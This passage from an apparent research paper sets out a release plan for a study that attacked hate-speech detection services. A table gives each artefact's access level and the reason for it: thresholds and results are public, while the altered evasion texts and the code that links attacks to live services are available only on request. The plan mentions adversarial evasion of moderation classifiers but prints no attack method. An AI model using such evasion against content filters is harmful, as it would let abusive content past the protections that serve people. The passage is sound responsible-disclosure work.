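| Thresholds, dates, attack settings and results for each numbered text | Public | Readers can recalculate every rate and run paired tests without seeing any hate speech |
| Software for calculating the results | Public | It offers no help with evasion |
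| Clean texts and their labels | Public or on request, depending on the source | Other teams need them to repeat the test, but the original posts may have privacy or licence limits |
| Altered texts | On request | Anyone could post them as they are |
| Code that connects an attack to a live service | On request, to researchers and the vendor | It saves an attacker work and could overload the service |

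Someone other than the authors, such as a university library or data archive, should handle the requests and publish the criteria for access and a target response time. A buyer who wants to check a vendor's claims has as good a reason to ask as an academic does. A library or archive can also keep granting access after the authors have left, so later researchers can repeat the test on new models.
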